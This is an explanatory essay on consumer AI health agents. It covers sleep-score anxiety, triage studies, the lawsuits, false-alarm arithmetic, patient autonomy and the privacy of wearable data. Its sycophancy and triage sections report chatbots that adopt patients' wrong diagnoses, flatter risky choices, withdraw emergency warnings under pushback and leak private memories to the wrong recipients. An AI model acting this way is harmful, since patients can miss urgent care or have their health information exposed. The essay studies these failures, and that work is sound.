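A score can also affect the patient directly. Sleep researchers call an unhealthy preoccupation with perfect sleep data orthosomnia. *Prevalence of Orthosomnia in a General Population Sample* surveyed 523 people and counted someone as a case if they owned a sleep tracker, had symptoms of insomnia, worried a lot about sleep and did not have severe general anxiety. The share of the sample that qualified was 3.0%, 8.6% or 14.0%, depending on how much worry the definition required.

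These figures don't show that trackers cause the worry. People who already sleep badly have more reason to buy one, and the definition excluded everyone without a device, however much they worried. Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022) found experimental evidence against this in *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*. They gave 54 healthy sleepers a made-up sleep score, randomly good or poor, and told them it was real. The poor scores did not give people more racing thoughts at bedtime or make them feel they slept worse.

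One false score is a much weaker influence than a score every morning, though, and people with insomnia may react differently from healthy sleepers. The trial protocol also warns that some devices compare users with the general population, which could increase anxiety. However, *Sleep, Health Care–Seeking Behaviors, and Perceptions* notes that some studies link sleep wearables to better sleep. Scores most likely harm a minority of anxious sleepers and do most people little damage. An agent could stop showing the nightly score to someone who sleeps worse from worrying about it.

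### Telling patients what they want to hear

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. It probably comes partly from training on human ratings, because people often prefer answers that support what they already think.

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *npj Digital Medicine*) tested five models with illogical requests about 50 drugs. Each request asked for false information that treated a drug's brand name and generic name as two different drugs. Earlier work had shown that the models could match these names almost perfectly. A patient could make the same kind of request by accident, such as asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is acetaminophen.

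The models had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests, and the smaller of two Llama 3 models complied with 47. The larger Llama model refused the most requests, but still fewer than half.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o did much better when the researchers told them they could refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first, refusing and giving the correct reason in 47 of 50 cases. Extra training on 300 examples raised GPT-4o mini's refusal rate on a separate set of cancer drugs from 12% to 100%. But the retrained model fulfilled only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and the smaller Llama model only 12 of 20, so a patient could lose a fair amount of useful help.

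In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,391 cases from medical exam questions and published case reports. Each model listed its five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms. On average, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis as the most likely one in 23.2% of conversations. Newer models resist this pressure better.

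When the wrong diagnosis was close to the right one, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. When the patient claimed to have an invented disease, Claude Sonnet 5 never agreed, and GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 2.8% of the time. Gemma 3 27B, an older open model, agreed half the time.

Besides adopting the patient's diagnosis, the models also switched to others. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a close alternative, usually to one the patient hadn't mentioned. Across the models, patients who expressed doubt without naming a disease often caused more changes than those who named one. Some changes may have been improvements, since the first diagnosis was not always right, but the patient had given no medical reason for any of them.

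Manoranjan and colleagues also recount the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. In 2025, an AI convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. He refused the treatment, even after his son contacted two researchers whose study the AI had cited and both contradicted the AI. He eventually relented, but too late for the treatment to save him.

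Longer arguments put more pressure on a model. In *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026), a simulated user first asked about an unsafe belief, then appealed to personal experience, to friends and to online articles, and finally demanded agreement. Across 600 dialogues and 20 models, the share of replies that supported the unsafe belief rose from 5.9% at the first turn to 75.7% at the fifth. Explicitly telling the models to resist pressure reduced the rate over all five turns from about 58% to 44%.

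Most of those 20 models were small or older open models, so the averages overstate the risk from today's leading products. GPT-5.4 mini did best, at 21.9% over all five turns. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that even GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 occasionally gave in.

An agent can also make a patient more afraid by agreeing with them. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* gives the example of someone who fears having caught HIV from a door handle. A clinician would challenge the fear, but a sycophantic model might list, in a soothing tone, unlikely ways the infection could have happened, and so reinforce the patient's belief that the danger deserves attention.

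### Missing an emergency

The best-known test of a consumer health agent is a study of ChatGPT Health by Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the design. The researchers wrote 60 scenarios across 21 specialties, from minor complaints to emergencies. Three physicians independently judged the urgency of each, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The team then ran each scenario in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and insurance coverage and whether someone played down the symptoms, which produced 960 responses.

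ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed, and over-triaged 65% of the non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. It did well on obvious emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. In one asthma scenario, however, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised the patient to wait.

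ChatGPT Health was supposed to show alerts directing users at high risk of suicide to a US crisis line. But the alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when a user described how they intended to harm themselves.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection" of how ChatGPT performs in practice. The company told Medical Economics that it had designed the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that the product was still in limited release.

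Outside researchers also criticised the study's instructions, which told ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message and answer even if it would normally ask a question. Their paper, *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026), tested each of five other models on an asthma emergency 25 times with the letter choices and 25 times with free-text answers. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in only 4 of its 25 letter answers but in all 25 free-text answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in none of its letter answers and all of its free-text answers. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

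This shows that the format can produce failures, but not that it caused ChatGPT Health's failures, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't access that product from Australia. When they removed the exam-style instructions from the original study's prompts for two emergencies, some models did better and others did worse. They also point out that most of the emergencies missed in the original study were asthma cases. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often real users receive dangerous advice, though it is a good reason to test further. The critics don't address the suicide alerts.

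Longer conversations aren't always safer, either. *CARE-Bench* (2026) argues that a single-message test can't show whether a system changes its advice correctly as the patient reveals more. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users to test three real WhatsApp health agents, in Kenya, South Africa and India, and found that the advice can change in the wrong direction. The agents used versions of ChatGPT, Claude or the medical model MedGemma.

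The agents typically recognised an emergency at first, then withdrew the warning when the user played it down. One simulated user was 18 weeks pregnant and bleeding. When she said the bleeding had started after sex and had stopped, the agent told her this was usually not a problem. In Kenya, the agent at first kept to its advice in only two of nine such scenarios, but after several rounds of changes it did so in all of them.

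Changing the model's instructions was not enough to achieve this, because some of the faults were in the software around the model. A "thanks" could end a session while a safety concern was unresolved. In another case, a user wrote that voices were telling her to harm her baby, and the software sent the message to a menu instead of to the agent or a human. Two members of the team work for UserTrace, the company behind the testing system, but the faults they describe are specific enough for other developers to look for.

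Mittal and colleagues also explain why companies may overlook this kind of failure. A user who wants reassurance and gets it will probably rate the answer highly, so the mistake raises satisfaction scores.

OpenAI has changed its models since the test of ChatGPT Health. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users received in May, missed warning signs and necessary referrals less often than older models did, and less often than physicians who wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is for paying users, did even better on the company's health tests. No published study appears to have repeated the 60 scenarios with either model.

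A broader test covered mental health emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that the chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency cases, or 5.5%. In all 23, the chatbot recommended care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. This is much better than 52%, but each message contained every relevant fact and typically ran to more than 500 words, whereas a person in crisis may write one line.

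### The Winters lawsuit

In July 2026, Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI in a California court, accusing the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of negligence and of practising medicine without authorisation (MLex's *ChatGPT's advice led to nearly fatal health crisis* (2026)). The details below are his allegations from Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026).

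Winters began using ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o, in June 2024. He had a history of gut problems and felt doctors had dismissed him. In June 2025, he started having severe dizzy spells. ChatGPT told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to recover in a recliner. When he said people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave".

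Late on 12 July or early on 13 July, Winters reported a tender groin, and ChatGPT told him it was probably not dangerous. Hours later, he nearly died from blood clots in both lungs. His doctors concluded that the clots had developed because he had moved so little, and said that smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness. One doctor wrote that he did not believe Winters had dysautonomia.

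Winters had no connected medical records, and ChatGPT Health did not yet exist. But he uploaded laboratory results and X-rays, and ChatGPT stored memories about him, including that he wanted to focus on trusting God. According to the complaint, it then mixed religious encouragement into its medical advice. If so, the memory made poor advice more persuasive without making it more accurate, and an agent with years of memories could have the same effect on any patient.

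The complaint is one side's account and quotes the messages that support it. Even by that account, the emergency workers who examined Winters after a dizzy spell in church had also found him stable. A court would have to decide whether better answers would have led him to go to hospital in time.

### Gaps in the record

An agent with full access to a patient's records would avoid some of these mistakes but make others. OpenAI warns that connected information may be incomplete or out of date, and that a drug may stay on the medication list after the patient has stopped taking it.

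For example, suppose the woman with the HbA1c of 6.2% collected the prednisone but never took it because she had read about the side effects. Her record would still list the prescription, so the agent would suggest the steroid as a possible cause of her rising blood sugar. She might then wait months for a nonexistent steroid effect to wear off. To avoid this, the agent could first ask, "Your record shows prednisone since September. Are you taking it?"

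Missing entries in a patient's record are harder to notice than wrong ones. In a hypothetical example, 10% of patients like her take a drug that reacts dangerously with a new medicine, and the connected records list the drug for 70% of those who take it. If her record doesn't list it, the chance that she takes it is still 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.90), or about 3%. That may be low enough for the agent to suggest a recipe, but it is too high for the agent to approve the new medicine without asking her whether she takes the drug.

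Patients can't always supply the information an agent is missing. Mittal and colleagues tested an Indian agent that screened people for a breathing exercise programme that was unsafe for some patients. The simulated users, like the real ones, sometimes knew their tablets only by colour and shape. The MedGemma version also missed Hindi phrases such as "only for a week", which could decide whether someone was eligible. The first round of tests produced four unsafe enrolments, and the revised agent made none.

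An agent may use the wrong person's information. In the Kenyan tests, all the simulated users wrote from one phone number, and the agent kept a single memory for that number. It addressed a farmer as though he were a new mother from an earlier conversation. The same confusion could occur when relatives share a phone.

### Too many alarms

An agent that checks data continuously has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose 10,000 people wear a watch that checks weekly for a dangerous heart rhythm, and 50 of them have that rhythm. Each week, the check detects 90% of those 50 and gives a false alarm to 0.5% of everyone else.

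| | After one check | After 52 checks |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition who have had an alert | 45 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| People without it who have had an alert | 50 of 9,950 | 2,283 of 9,950 |
| Share of alerted people who have the condition | 47% | 2% |

The chance that a healthy person gets through the year without a false alarm is 0.995 to the power of 52, or about 77%, so about 23% of healthy people receive at least one. The watch's accuracy doesn't change during the year, but healthy people greatly outnumber ill ones, and each healthy person has 52 chances of a false alarm.

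This assumes that false alarms occur at random. In practice, the same people may get them repeatedly, so fewer people would get any, but some would get many. If the alarms are random, having the agent wait for two positive checks in a row would reduce the number of healthy people alerted in a year from 2,283 to about 13. This would delay alerts by at least a week, which is acceptable for a slow disease but too long for a heart attack.

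Large blood panels have a similar problem. Laboratories often set the normal range for a marker to include 95% of healthy people. If Apple's planned test measured 50 unrelated markers with ranges set this way, 92% of healthy customers would have at least one abnormal result. Many markers rise and fall together, so the true share would be lower, but an agent that investigated every abnormal value would still send many healthy people for more tests.

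Some correct alerts still harm the patient through overdiagnosis, which means finding a real abnormality that would never have caused symptoms or shortened her life. For example, a watch might detect an irregular heart rhythm that lasts a few minutes and would never have led to a stroke. If the patient then takes a blood thinner, she accepts a higher risk of bleeding for no benefit. Neither she nor her doctor could tell afterwards that the drug was unnecessary, because it would look as if it had prevented a stroke.

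Current chatbots already lean towards caution. In the psychiatric tests, Weilnhammer and colleagues found that 763 of 786 wrong answers were too urgent. ChatGPT Health over-triaged most non-urgent cases, typically by suggesting a doctor's appointment to someone who only needed rest, but it sent none of those patients to an emergency department.

An agent that sends alerts more readily will miss fewer emergencies but raise more false alarms, and the right balance depends partly on the patient. Someone who would tolerate 20 false alarms to catch one real emergency should want an alert whenever the chance of an emergency is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. Someone who panics at every alert might accept only five false alarms, which raises the threshold to 1 in 6, or about 17%. For most people, a company sets this threshold without asking what they prefer.

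### When should an agent go against the patient's wishes?

The risks of sycophancy and missed emergencies suggest that an agent should sometimes maintain its advice when the patient disagrees. But if it overruled her whenever they disagreed, it would no longer be pursuing her goals.

An objective function helps to distinguish respect for a patient's preferences from sycophancy, because it keeps the probability of each outcome separate from the patient's score for it. If she objects to the agent's advice and offers a new fact, such as that the blood came from a cut, the probabilities should change. If she explains that she would rather accept some risk than spend a night in hospital, the scores should change. If she only repeats that it's surely fine, neither should change, but a sycophantic agent would treat her insistence as evidence.

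John Stuart Mill drew a related distinction in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows the danger and might still want to cross, the bystander should generally warn him and let him choose, because stopping him would override an informed choice.

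The pregnant woman in the Kenyan test is close to the first situation, because she presumably wants a healthy pregnancy and is mistaken about what threatens it. The revised agent kept to its advice through six objections, and when she said her partner was at work, it suggested a neighbour or a taxi. It corrected her belief and made her own goal easier to reach. If she understood the danger and still decided to stay at home, the agent should tell her which symptoms to watch for and how to get help quickly, but it should not send an ambulance against her will.

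Standing firm can also be a mistake. In a test about reduced fetal movement, the revised agent kept urging emergency care although the user said her midwife had advised otherwise. Mittal and colleagues count this as a success, but the agent should at least have asked whether the midwife had just examined her, because that would be new evidence. In South Africa, an agent refused seven times to tell a parent that a child with possible meningitis could wait until morning, yet it never recommended anything more urgent than visiting a clinic or pharmacy soon. The agent also had less reason to defer to the parent, who was choosing for a child who had no say.

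Suppose a 78-year-old man with advanced cancer declines chemotherapy after discussing it with his oncologist. He understands that it would probably give him a few more months, but he would rather spend the time he has at home. The agent could check once that he has the facts right, then help him arrange pain relief and tell his family. If it kept warning him, or contacted his daughter to change his mind, it would override an informed choice.

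Joe Riley also refused cancer treatment, but because he wrongly believed he had a complication. An agent can't tell these two men apart by their choices. It could ask each to explain in his own words what he expects to happen with and without treatment. That would reveal the difference only if the agent checked their answers against a source other than itself, because Riley's error came from an AI. An agent should therefore ask a patient to confirm the medical facts with a doctor before it helps him act on a refusal that could kill him.

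How much certainty the agent needs also depends on what it does. A warning burdens the patient little, so modest evidence can justify one. A refusal withdraws the agent's help but leaves the patient free to act. For example, an agent should refuse to design a dangerous drug mixture, even for someone who knows the risks. The family of a student who died of an overdose alleges that ChatGPT recommended combining Xanax and kratom, a plant-based drug, and suggested adding Benadryl (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026)). An agent asked for such a mixture should still explain why it is dangerous and which symptoms call for an ambulance, because a user who gets no answer may take the drugs anyway.

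An agent needs the strongest grounds for calling for help, because the call sends strangers to the patient's door and tells them about her health. It may have those grounds if she can't decide for herself, for instance because a fall has left her unconscious, or if she authorised the call in advance. Even then, if only 2% of the people a watch alerts are in danger, 49 of every 50 automatic calls would be false alarms. The agent could first ask whether she is all right and call only if she doesn't answer within a minute.

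Suicide is the hardest case. A crisis can distort a person's judgement and may pass within hours, so a stated wish to die is weak evidence of an informed choice. An agent should always offer a crisis line and urge the person to contact someone they trust. It is less clear whether the agent should also alert emergency services against the person's wishes. Doing so could save a life, but some of the people at greatest risk may stop telling an agent how they feel if they expect it to report them.

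## What can stored health data reveal, and to whom?

Even an agent that never alerts anyone stores information that other people might see. These people include staff at the company that runs the agent, the maker of the patient's watch, a thief who breaks into either company's systems, a partner who picks up the patient's phone, and anyone the agent writes to on the patient's behalf. What each could learn depends on what the agent has stored, and it may have stored the same fact in several forms.

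### Four layers of storage

The raw sensor stream contains measurements, such as the 288 readings a day from a glucose monitor that takes one every five minutes. Imported records come from clinics, laboratories and pharmacies. The agent itself produces summaries and inferences, such as a weekly sleep report or a suspected side effect. Memories are what the agent has kept from its conversations with the patient.

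*Personal Care Utility* (Abbasian, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for an agent that draws conclusions from health readings. The agent would group readings into events such as "slept poorly" or "missed dose", then estimate the person's current state from several events. It would save lasting patterns in a personal model, including her usual values, typical responses to food or exercise, and preferences. These conclusions can reveal more than the readings do. A fasting glucose of 115 mg/dL would mean little to most strangers, but a note that it is well above her usual 90 would show them that something has changed.

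Suppose a 31-year-old woman becomes pregnant and miscarries some weeks later. She deletes two months of data from her watch because she doesn't want to see them again.

| Layer | What the agent had stored | After she deletes the watch data |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor stream | Heart rate and skin temperature | Gone |
| Imported records | A positive pregnancy test from her clinic | Still there |
| Summaries and inferences | "Resting heart rate up since March, consistent with early pregnancy" | Still there |
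| Memories | "Avoiding soft cheese, due in November" | Still there |

Anyone who opened the agent could still learn about the pregnancy, and the agent might ask her in October whether she has packed for the hospital.

This can happen because the layers are usually stored separately. For example, HiMe, a health agent that people can run on their own computers, keeps sensor signals in one store and memories, the user's profile and finished reports in separate tables of the same database (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026). Deleting the signals would not remove a report based on them unless the software linked the two. HiMe already saves the evidence behind the numbers it reports, so a designer could use that evidence to find every conclusion that depends on the deleted readings.

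### Why continuous data are hard to anonymise

Wearable data often reach more parties than users expect. *What Clinicians Should Tell Patients About Wearable Devices and Data Privacy*, a review, advises doctors to tell patients that the manufacturer probably owns their data and is very likely to share or sell them. It cites a survey of 106 users of health apps and wearables, 53% of whom did not know how their device handled their personal information. Companies often promise in their privacy policies to de-identify the data (remove names, addresses and other direct identifiers) before sharing or selling them.

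De-identification works poorly when the remaining data are distinctive, and with enough characteristics per person, almost any combination becomes rare. Suppose a person's waking time, rounded to the nearest half hour, could take any of six values each day. A single week then has 6⁷ = 279,936 possible patterns, enough to give everyone in a medium-sized city a different one. People have routines, so far fewer patterns occur in practice, but adding bedtimes and step counts multiplies the possibilities again. *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* points to the same distinctiveness in earlier cases that involved people's film ratings or search terms.

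Bodily patterns, such as the shape of a heartbeat or the rhythm of a walk, can also identify a person. In a review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, *Does deidentification of data from wearable devices give us a false sense of security?*, Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues (2023) found 72 studies that had identified people from wearable data. The studies typically picked the right person 86% to 100% of the time, and some needed only 1 to 300 seconds of recording.

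The review's preprint, *Does de-identification of data from wearable Biometric Monitoring Technologies*, describes a study in which 50 seconds of wrist movement during toothbrushing identified people in a group of 51 with 96% accuracy. Another study recognised five firefighters almost perfectly from single heartbeats, even six months after the first recording. However, all but four of the reviewed studies had fewer than 100 participants, and the eight heart studies had 15 on average. It is much easier to identify someone among 15 people than among a million.

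To identify someone from a match, the observer also needs a second set of data that includes the person's name. Chikwetu and colleagues imagine an employee who hides his HIV status from his employer and takes part in a stroke study that shares its data. If the employer had some of his sensor readings, perhaps from a workplace fitness programme, it could match them to the study data and learn his status.

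### Does identification work in large groups?

The largest test in everyday life used data from wrist sensors that thousands of Americans had worn for up to a week in a national health survey. In *Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES*, Koffman, Muschelli and Crainiceanu (2025) used software to find when each person was walking. They then compared each movement reading with readings from a fraction of a second earlier and counted how often each combination occurred. This gave up to 432 numbers describing how each person walks, which they used to train a statistical model to recognise that person.

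The researchers used only three minutes of walking data per person. They tested the models either on other seconds of data from the same mix of days or, more realistically, on data from a later day. The table shows how often the models' first guesses were right.

| People in the group | Same mix of days | Later day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 28% |
| 500 | 50% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 11% |
| Everyone, with the best method | 41% of 13,367 | 5% of 10,770 |

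A 5% success rate is low, but over 500 times better than chance. The same model placed the right person in the top 1% of candidates, a shortlist of about 108 people, 26% of the time. An observer who also knew the person's age, sex and home town could often shorten that list considerably. Using 30 minutes of walking data instead of three raised accuracy in groups of 100 on a later day from roughly 26% to 59%, and a health agent may store years of data.

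*Sharing digital health data responsibly* (Nebeker, Samiei and Kumar, 2026) cites a higher figure from the WristPrint study, which re-identified people with 96% accuracy from one day of raw movement data. The results don't necessarily conflict, because a full day contains much more information than three minutes, and accuracy depends heavily on the size of the group. Three minutes of walking would rarely be enough to name a stranger in a large city. The risk is much greater for someone whose employer, insurer or former partner already has data with names attached and only a few hundred people to search.

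An attacker can also match health data to the wrong person. In *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025) studied recordings of the heart's electrical activity from about 109 people. Their hypothetical attacker has named recordings of some people but doesn't know which of them appear in the other data. The attacker's model had to match each person to a name or label them "unknown". It was about 85% accurate overall, but it wrongly matched 15.6% of the unknown people to a named person and missed 12.8% of the people it should have identified.

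At those rates, an attacker searching 10,100 recordings for 100 people it knows would recognise at most 87 of them and wrongly match about 1,560 strangers, so only about one match in 20 would be correct. The attacker could demand more certainty and accept fewer matches, but a careless insurer or employer might attribute a stranger's heart disease to the wrong person.

### What can an observer infer?

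An observer who has the patient's name may learn facts she never disclosed. Medication lists are probably the easiest source. Doctors often prescribe buprenorphine for opioid addiction, for instance, so its name can reveal a history of drug use even if the record lists no diagnosis.

Sensor data support less certain conclusions, such as the predictions of insulin resistance and heart disease risk by Google's SensorFM model. *Beyond Sensor Data* (2025) trained a model on tens of millions of person-weeks of behavioural measurements, such as activity. Adding this model to an existing model of pulse signals improved most of the health predictions. A new kind of data can therefore make the data already stored more revealing.

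Accuracy varies widely with what the software is trying to detect:

- **Irregular heart rhythm:** *Wearable Devices in Cardiovascular Care*, a review, gives a positive predictive value of 0.84 for alerts in the Apple Heart Study. Of the alerts that researchers could check against a heart recording, about 84 in 100 were correct.
- **Fever:** *Utilizing Wearable Device Data for Syndromic Surveillance* warns that detecting more cases has to be balanced against false positives, and that accuracy might change with the seasons as illnesses become more or less common.
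- **Fatigue and stress:** Liu and colleagues had language models describe people's fatigue, readiness and stress from wearable data alone, then compared the descriptions with what those people had reported. The best model earned 46% of the available points. Gemini 3.5 Flash earned under 15%, although it answered 94% of factual questions about such data correctly.

A pulse that stays high until four in the morning on some Saturdays might suggest stimulant use, but a night of dancing or a late shift could look similar. An observer who doesn't know the cause may still act on a guess.

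Combining weak clues can make a guess much stronger. In an invented example, 3% of the women of a certain age who use an agent are pregnant. One of them asks which fish to avoid, cancels a wine delivery and has a higher resting heart rate than usual. These clues are respectively five, four and three times as common among pregnant women as among others. If the clues are independent, the odds that she is pregnant rise from 3:97 to 180:97, or a 65% chance. She never mentioned a pregnancy, and two of the three clues came from outside her health data. An agent that acted on the guess would still be mistaken about roughly one in three women with the same clues.

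In their brief, Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that agents that work across many parts of a person's life could infer illness, cognitive decline, financial distress or immigration status from data they gathered for unrelated tasks. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduces MemJoin, a set of tests for privacy risks that build up in this way across separate sessions. Deleting a secret from an agent's memory doesn't help much if the agent can work it out again.

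### Information that belongs in one setting

Other people can learn a fact about someone without violating her privacy. The woman with the 6.2% HbA1c wants her doctor to see it and might tell her sister, but she would object if her landlord found out. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which someone gave the information. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared.

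An agent with one memory for everything has to apply these norms each time it writes a message. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can do this. It used ten fictional people, with an average of 147 facts each about matters such as their health, money, relationships and legal troubles. A model received all of one person's facts as memories, along with a task such as applying for a bank loan or explaining symptoms in an emergency room. It then wrote the message the recipient would see.

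For each task, GPT-5 labeled which facts were necessary to share and which were inappropriate. It did this in three roles: someone very protective of privacy, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned. The researchers counted only the facts that received the same label in all three roles, so the test excludes most debatable cases. On average, a task had about 7 facts to share and 84 to withhold.

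The violation rate is the share of facts that a model disclosed at least once in a task where it should have withheld them, with five attempts at each task. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that the model included.

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
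| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o shared the least information that it should have withheld, but it also left out more than half of what the recipient needed. Some disclosures were bizarre. A financial aid office learned that the applicant had started a higher dose of blood pressure medication. A bank's loan officer learned how much weight a customer had lost, and an emergency room learned about a withheld bonus.

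The violation rate is the share of facts that GPT-5 disclosed at least once, not the share of its messages that contained a secret, so it grows with use. With one attempt per task, GPT-5 had exposed 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. With five attempts per task, the share reached 25.1%, because the model disclosed different facts each time it received the same request.

The risk of disclosure adds up over many messages, as the risk of a false alarm does over repeated tests. If an agent has a 1% chance of including a particular health fact in any one message where it doesn't belong, and the messages are independent, the chance that the fact appears at least once is 33% after 40 such messages and 87% after 200. An agent that handles a patient's email could send 200 within a month or two.

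The models usually recognised which area of life a task concerned but were poor at choosing which details to share within it. When GPT-5 wrote to the financial aid office, it shared 81.7% of the necessary financial facts and 14.3% of the unnecessary ones. A health agent could easily make the same mistake with medical facts. A physiotherapist may need to know about a knee operation but not an abortion, although both are health information.

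Telling GPT-5 to prioritise privacy reduced violations, but the model also left out more of what recipients needed. Larger models in one family did better, though the improvement eventually levelled off with size. Letting a model reason before answering helped more, reducing violations with almost no loss of completeness.

These results are limited because the people were fictional, the models wrote single messages without tools, and GPT-5 was tested against its own labels. The judge counted only facts that a message stated in full, so it missed hints. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) adds that much of the released data has no labels, perhaps partly because Mireshghallah and colleagues left out the ambiguous cases. Newer models may well be more careful, but *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used the same test and found that harmless-looking training for helpfulness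 can weaken a model's judgement about when to use its memories. Such a model might, for example, mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

No one tried to cause these disclosures. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that hostile text in a message or document can also lead an agent to disclose data.

### Which protection works against whom?

No single measure protects all four layers from every observer. A phone lock doesn't protect data on the company's servers, and securing those servers doesn't stop a message from going to the wrong person.

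| Protection | Layer it mainly covers | Observer it works against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing on the device | Raw sensor stream | The agent's operator and anyone who breaks into its servers | A smaller, weaker model |
| Self-hosting | All four | The operator and the device maker's partners, if no data leave the patient's computer | The patient has to run and secure the system |
| Separating private memory from shared knowledge | Summaries and memories | Other users and people who maintain the shared knowledge | Less learning from one patient to the next |
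| Limited retention | Whatever the rule deletes | Future observers, such as a thief or the buyer of a bankrupt company's data | Long-term trends |
| Project-only memory | Memories | People to whom the agent writes about other matters | Useful links between parts of her life |

Stored health data should at least be encrypted. *Wearable Devices in Cardiovascular Care* cites audits that found unencrypted storage, insecure transmission and weak login checks in consumer devices. But encrypted storage doesn't stop a company that has the key from reading the data, and an agent that runs on the company's servers normally has to read the data there to use them.

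Processing on the device avoids this as long as the readings stay on the watch or phone. Nebeker and colleagues suggest that researchers combine readings there before sharing them. A sensor that takes 80 readings a second produces about 6.9 million a day, and the device could replace them with one step count. The count doesn't reveal how she walks, although a long series of daily counts could still be distinctive.

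An agent that stays entirely on a phone also needs a small language model. Of the 12 models for which Liu and colleagues give detailed results, the smallest answered none of the questions about wearable data correctly. In 47% of cases it gave a number without looking anything up. They conclude that such small models are not yet good enough to be health agents, but this could change soon. On 3 December, in *Introducing MedGemma 2*, Mohta and Golden (2026) announced an open health model that developers can use on servers or offline devices. According to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026), its small version answers 82.3% of questions correctly on MedQA, a medical exam test, compared with 69.1% for its predecessor. These scores don't show whether the model can analyse six months of sleep data.

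### Running the agent at home

Self-hosting allows a larger model because the model runs on a computer the patient controls. HiMe receives readings from her watch through her phone and stores them on that computer. A simple statistical check monitors the readings and starts the language model only when it detects something unusual. In tests with four models, this used 49 to 121 times fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) than regular checks by the model itself. It found more of the planted anomalies with two of the models and fewer with the other two.

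The best local models, two versions of Qwen, answered 91% of the data questions correctly, compared with 94% for the commercial model Gemini 3.5 Flash and 76% for GPT-5 mini, also commercial. In longer conversations, no model completed a realistic series of five requests without error in more than 44% of attempts, and most failed every time. Nine people without technical backgrounds used HiMe for two months and rated it between 4.0 and 4.7 out of 5 on different qualities, but the study didn't measure their health.

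HiMe protects the patient from the operator only if she sets it up to do so. It can also use models from 15 outside providers, and she can talk to it through messaging services such as Telegram and WeChat. If she chooses an outside model, its provider receives her questions and the data the agent attaches to them. She is also responsible for updates, backups and passwords, and a stolen laptop could expose all four layers. Liu and colleagues timed the local models on a data-centre chip, so the models would probably run more slowly on an ordinary home computer.

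### Keeping private memory apart

A company that serves many patients could instead separate what it learns about medicine from what it learns about each patient. *A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes HealthJev, earlier called HealthClaw, which is built this way. Its shared layers contain safety rules, medical knowledge and a list of tools. Its private layers contain lasting facts about the user, procedures that have worked for her, and records of past episodes. Sensitive details can stay on her side or be kept out of the memory.

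With this separation, the company can update medical guidance for everyone without opening anyone's history, and one patient's facts are less likely to appear in another's conversation. The separation doesn't stop the company from reading the private layers if they are on its servers. Lessons that the agent draws from past cases are hard to classify as shared or private. Li and colleagues show that collections of such lessons can improve performance on other tasks and with other models, which would give a company a reason to share them among patients. A lesson such as "check kidney function before recommending this painkiller" would be harmless to share, but one that mentioned a rare disease and a small town could identify the patient it came from.

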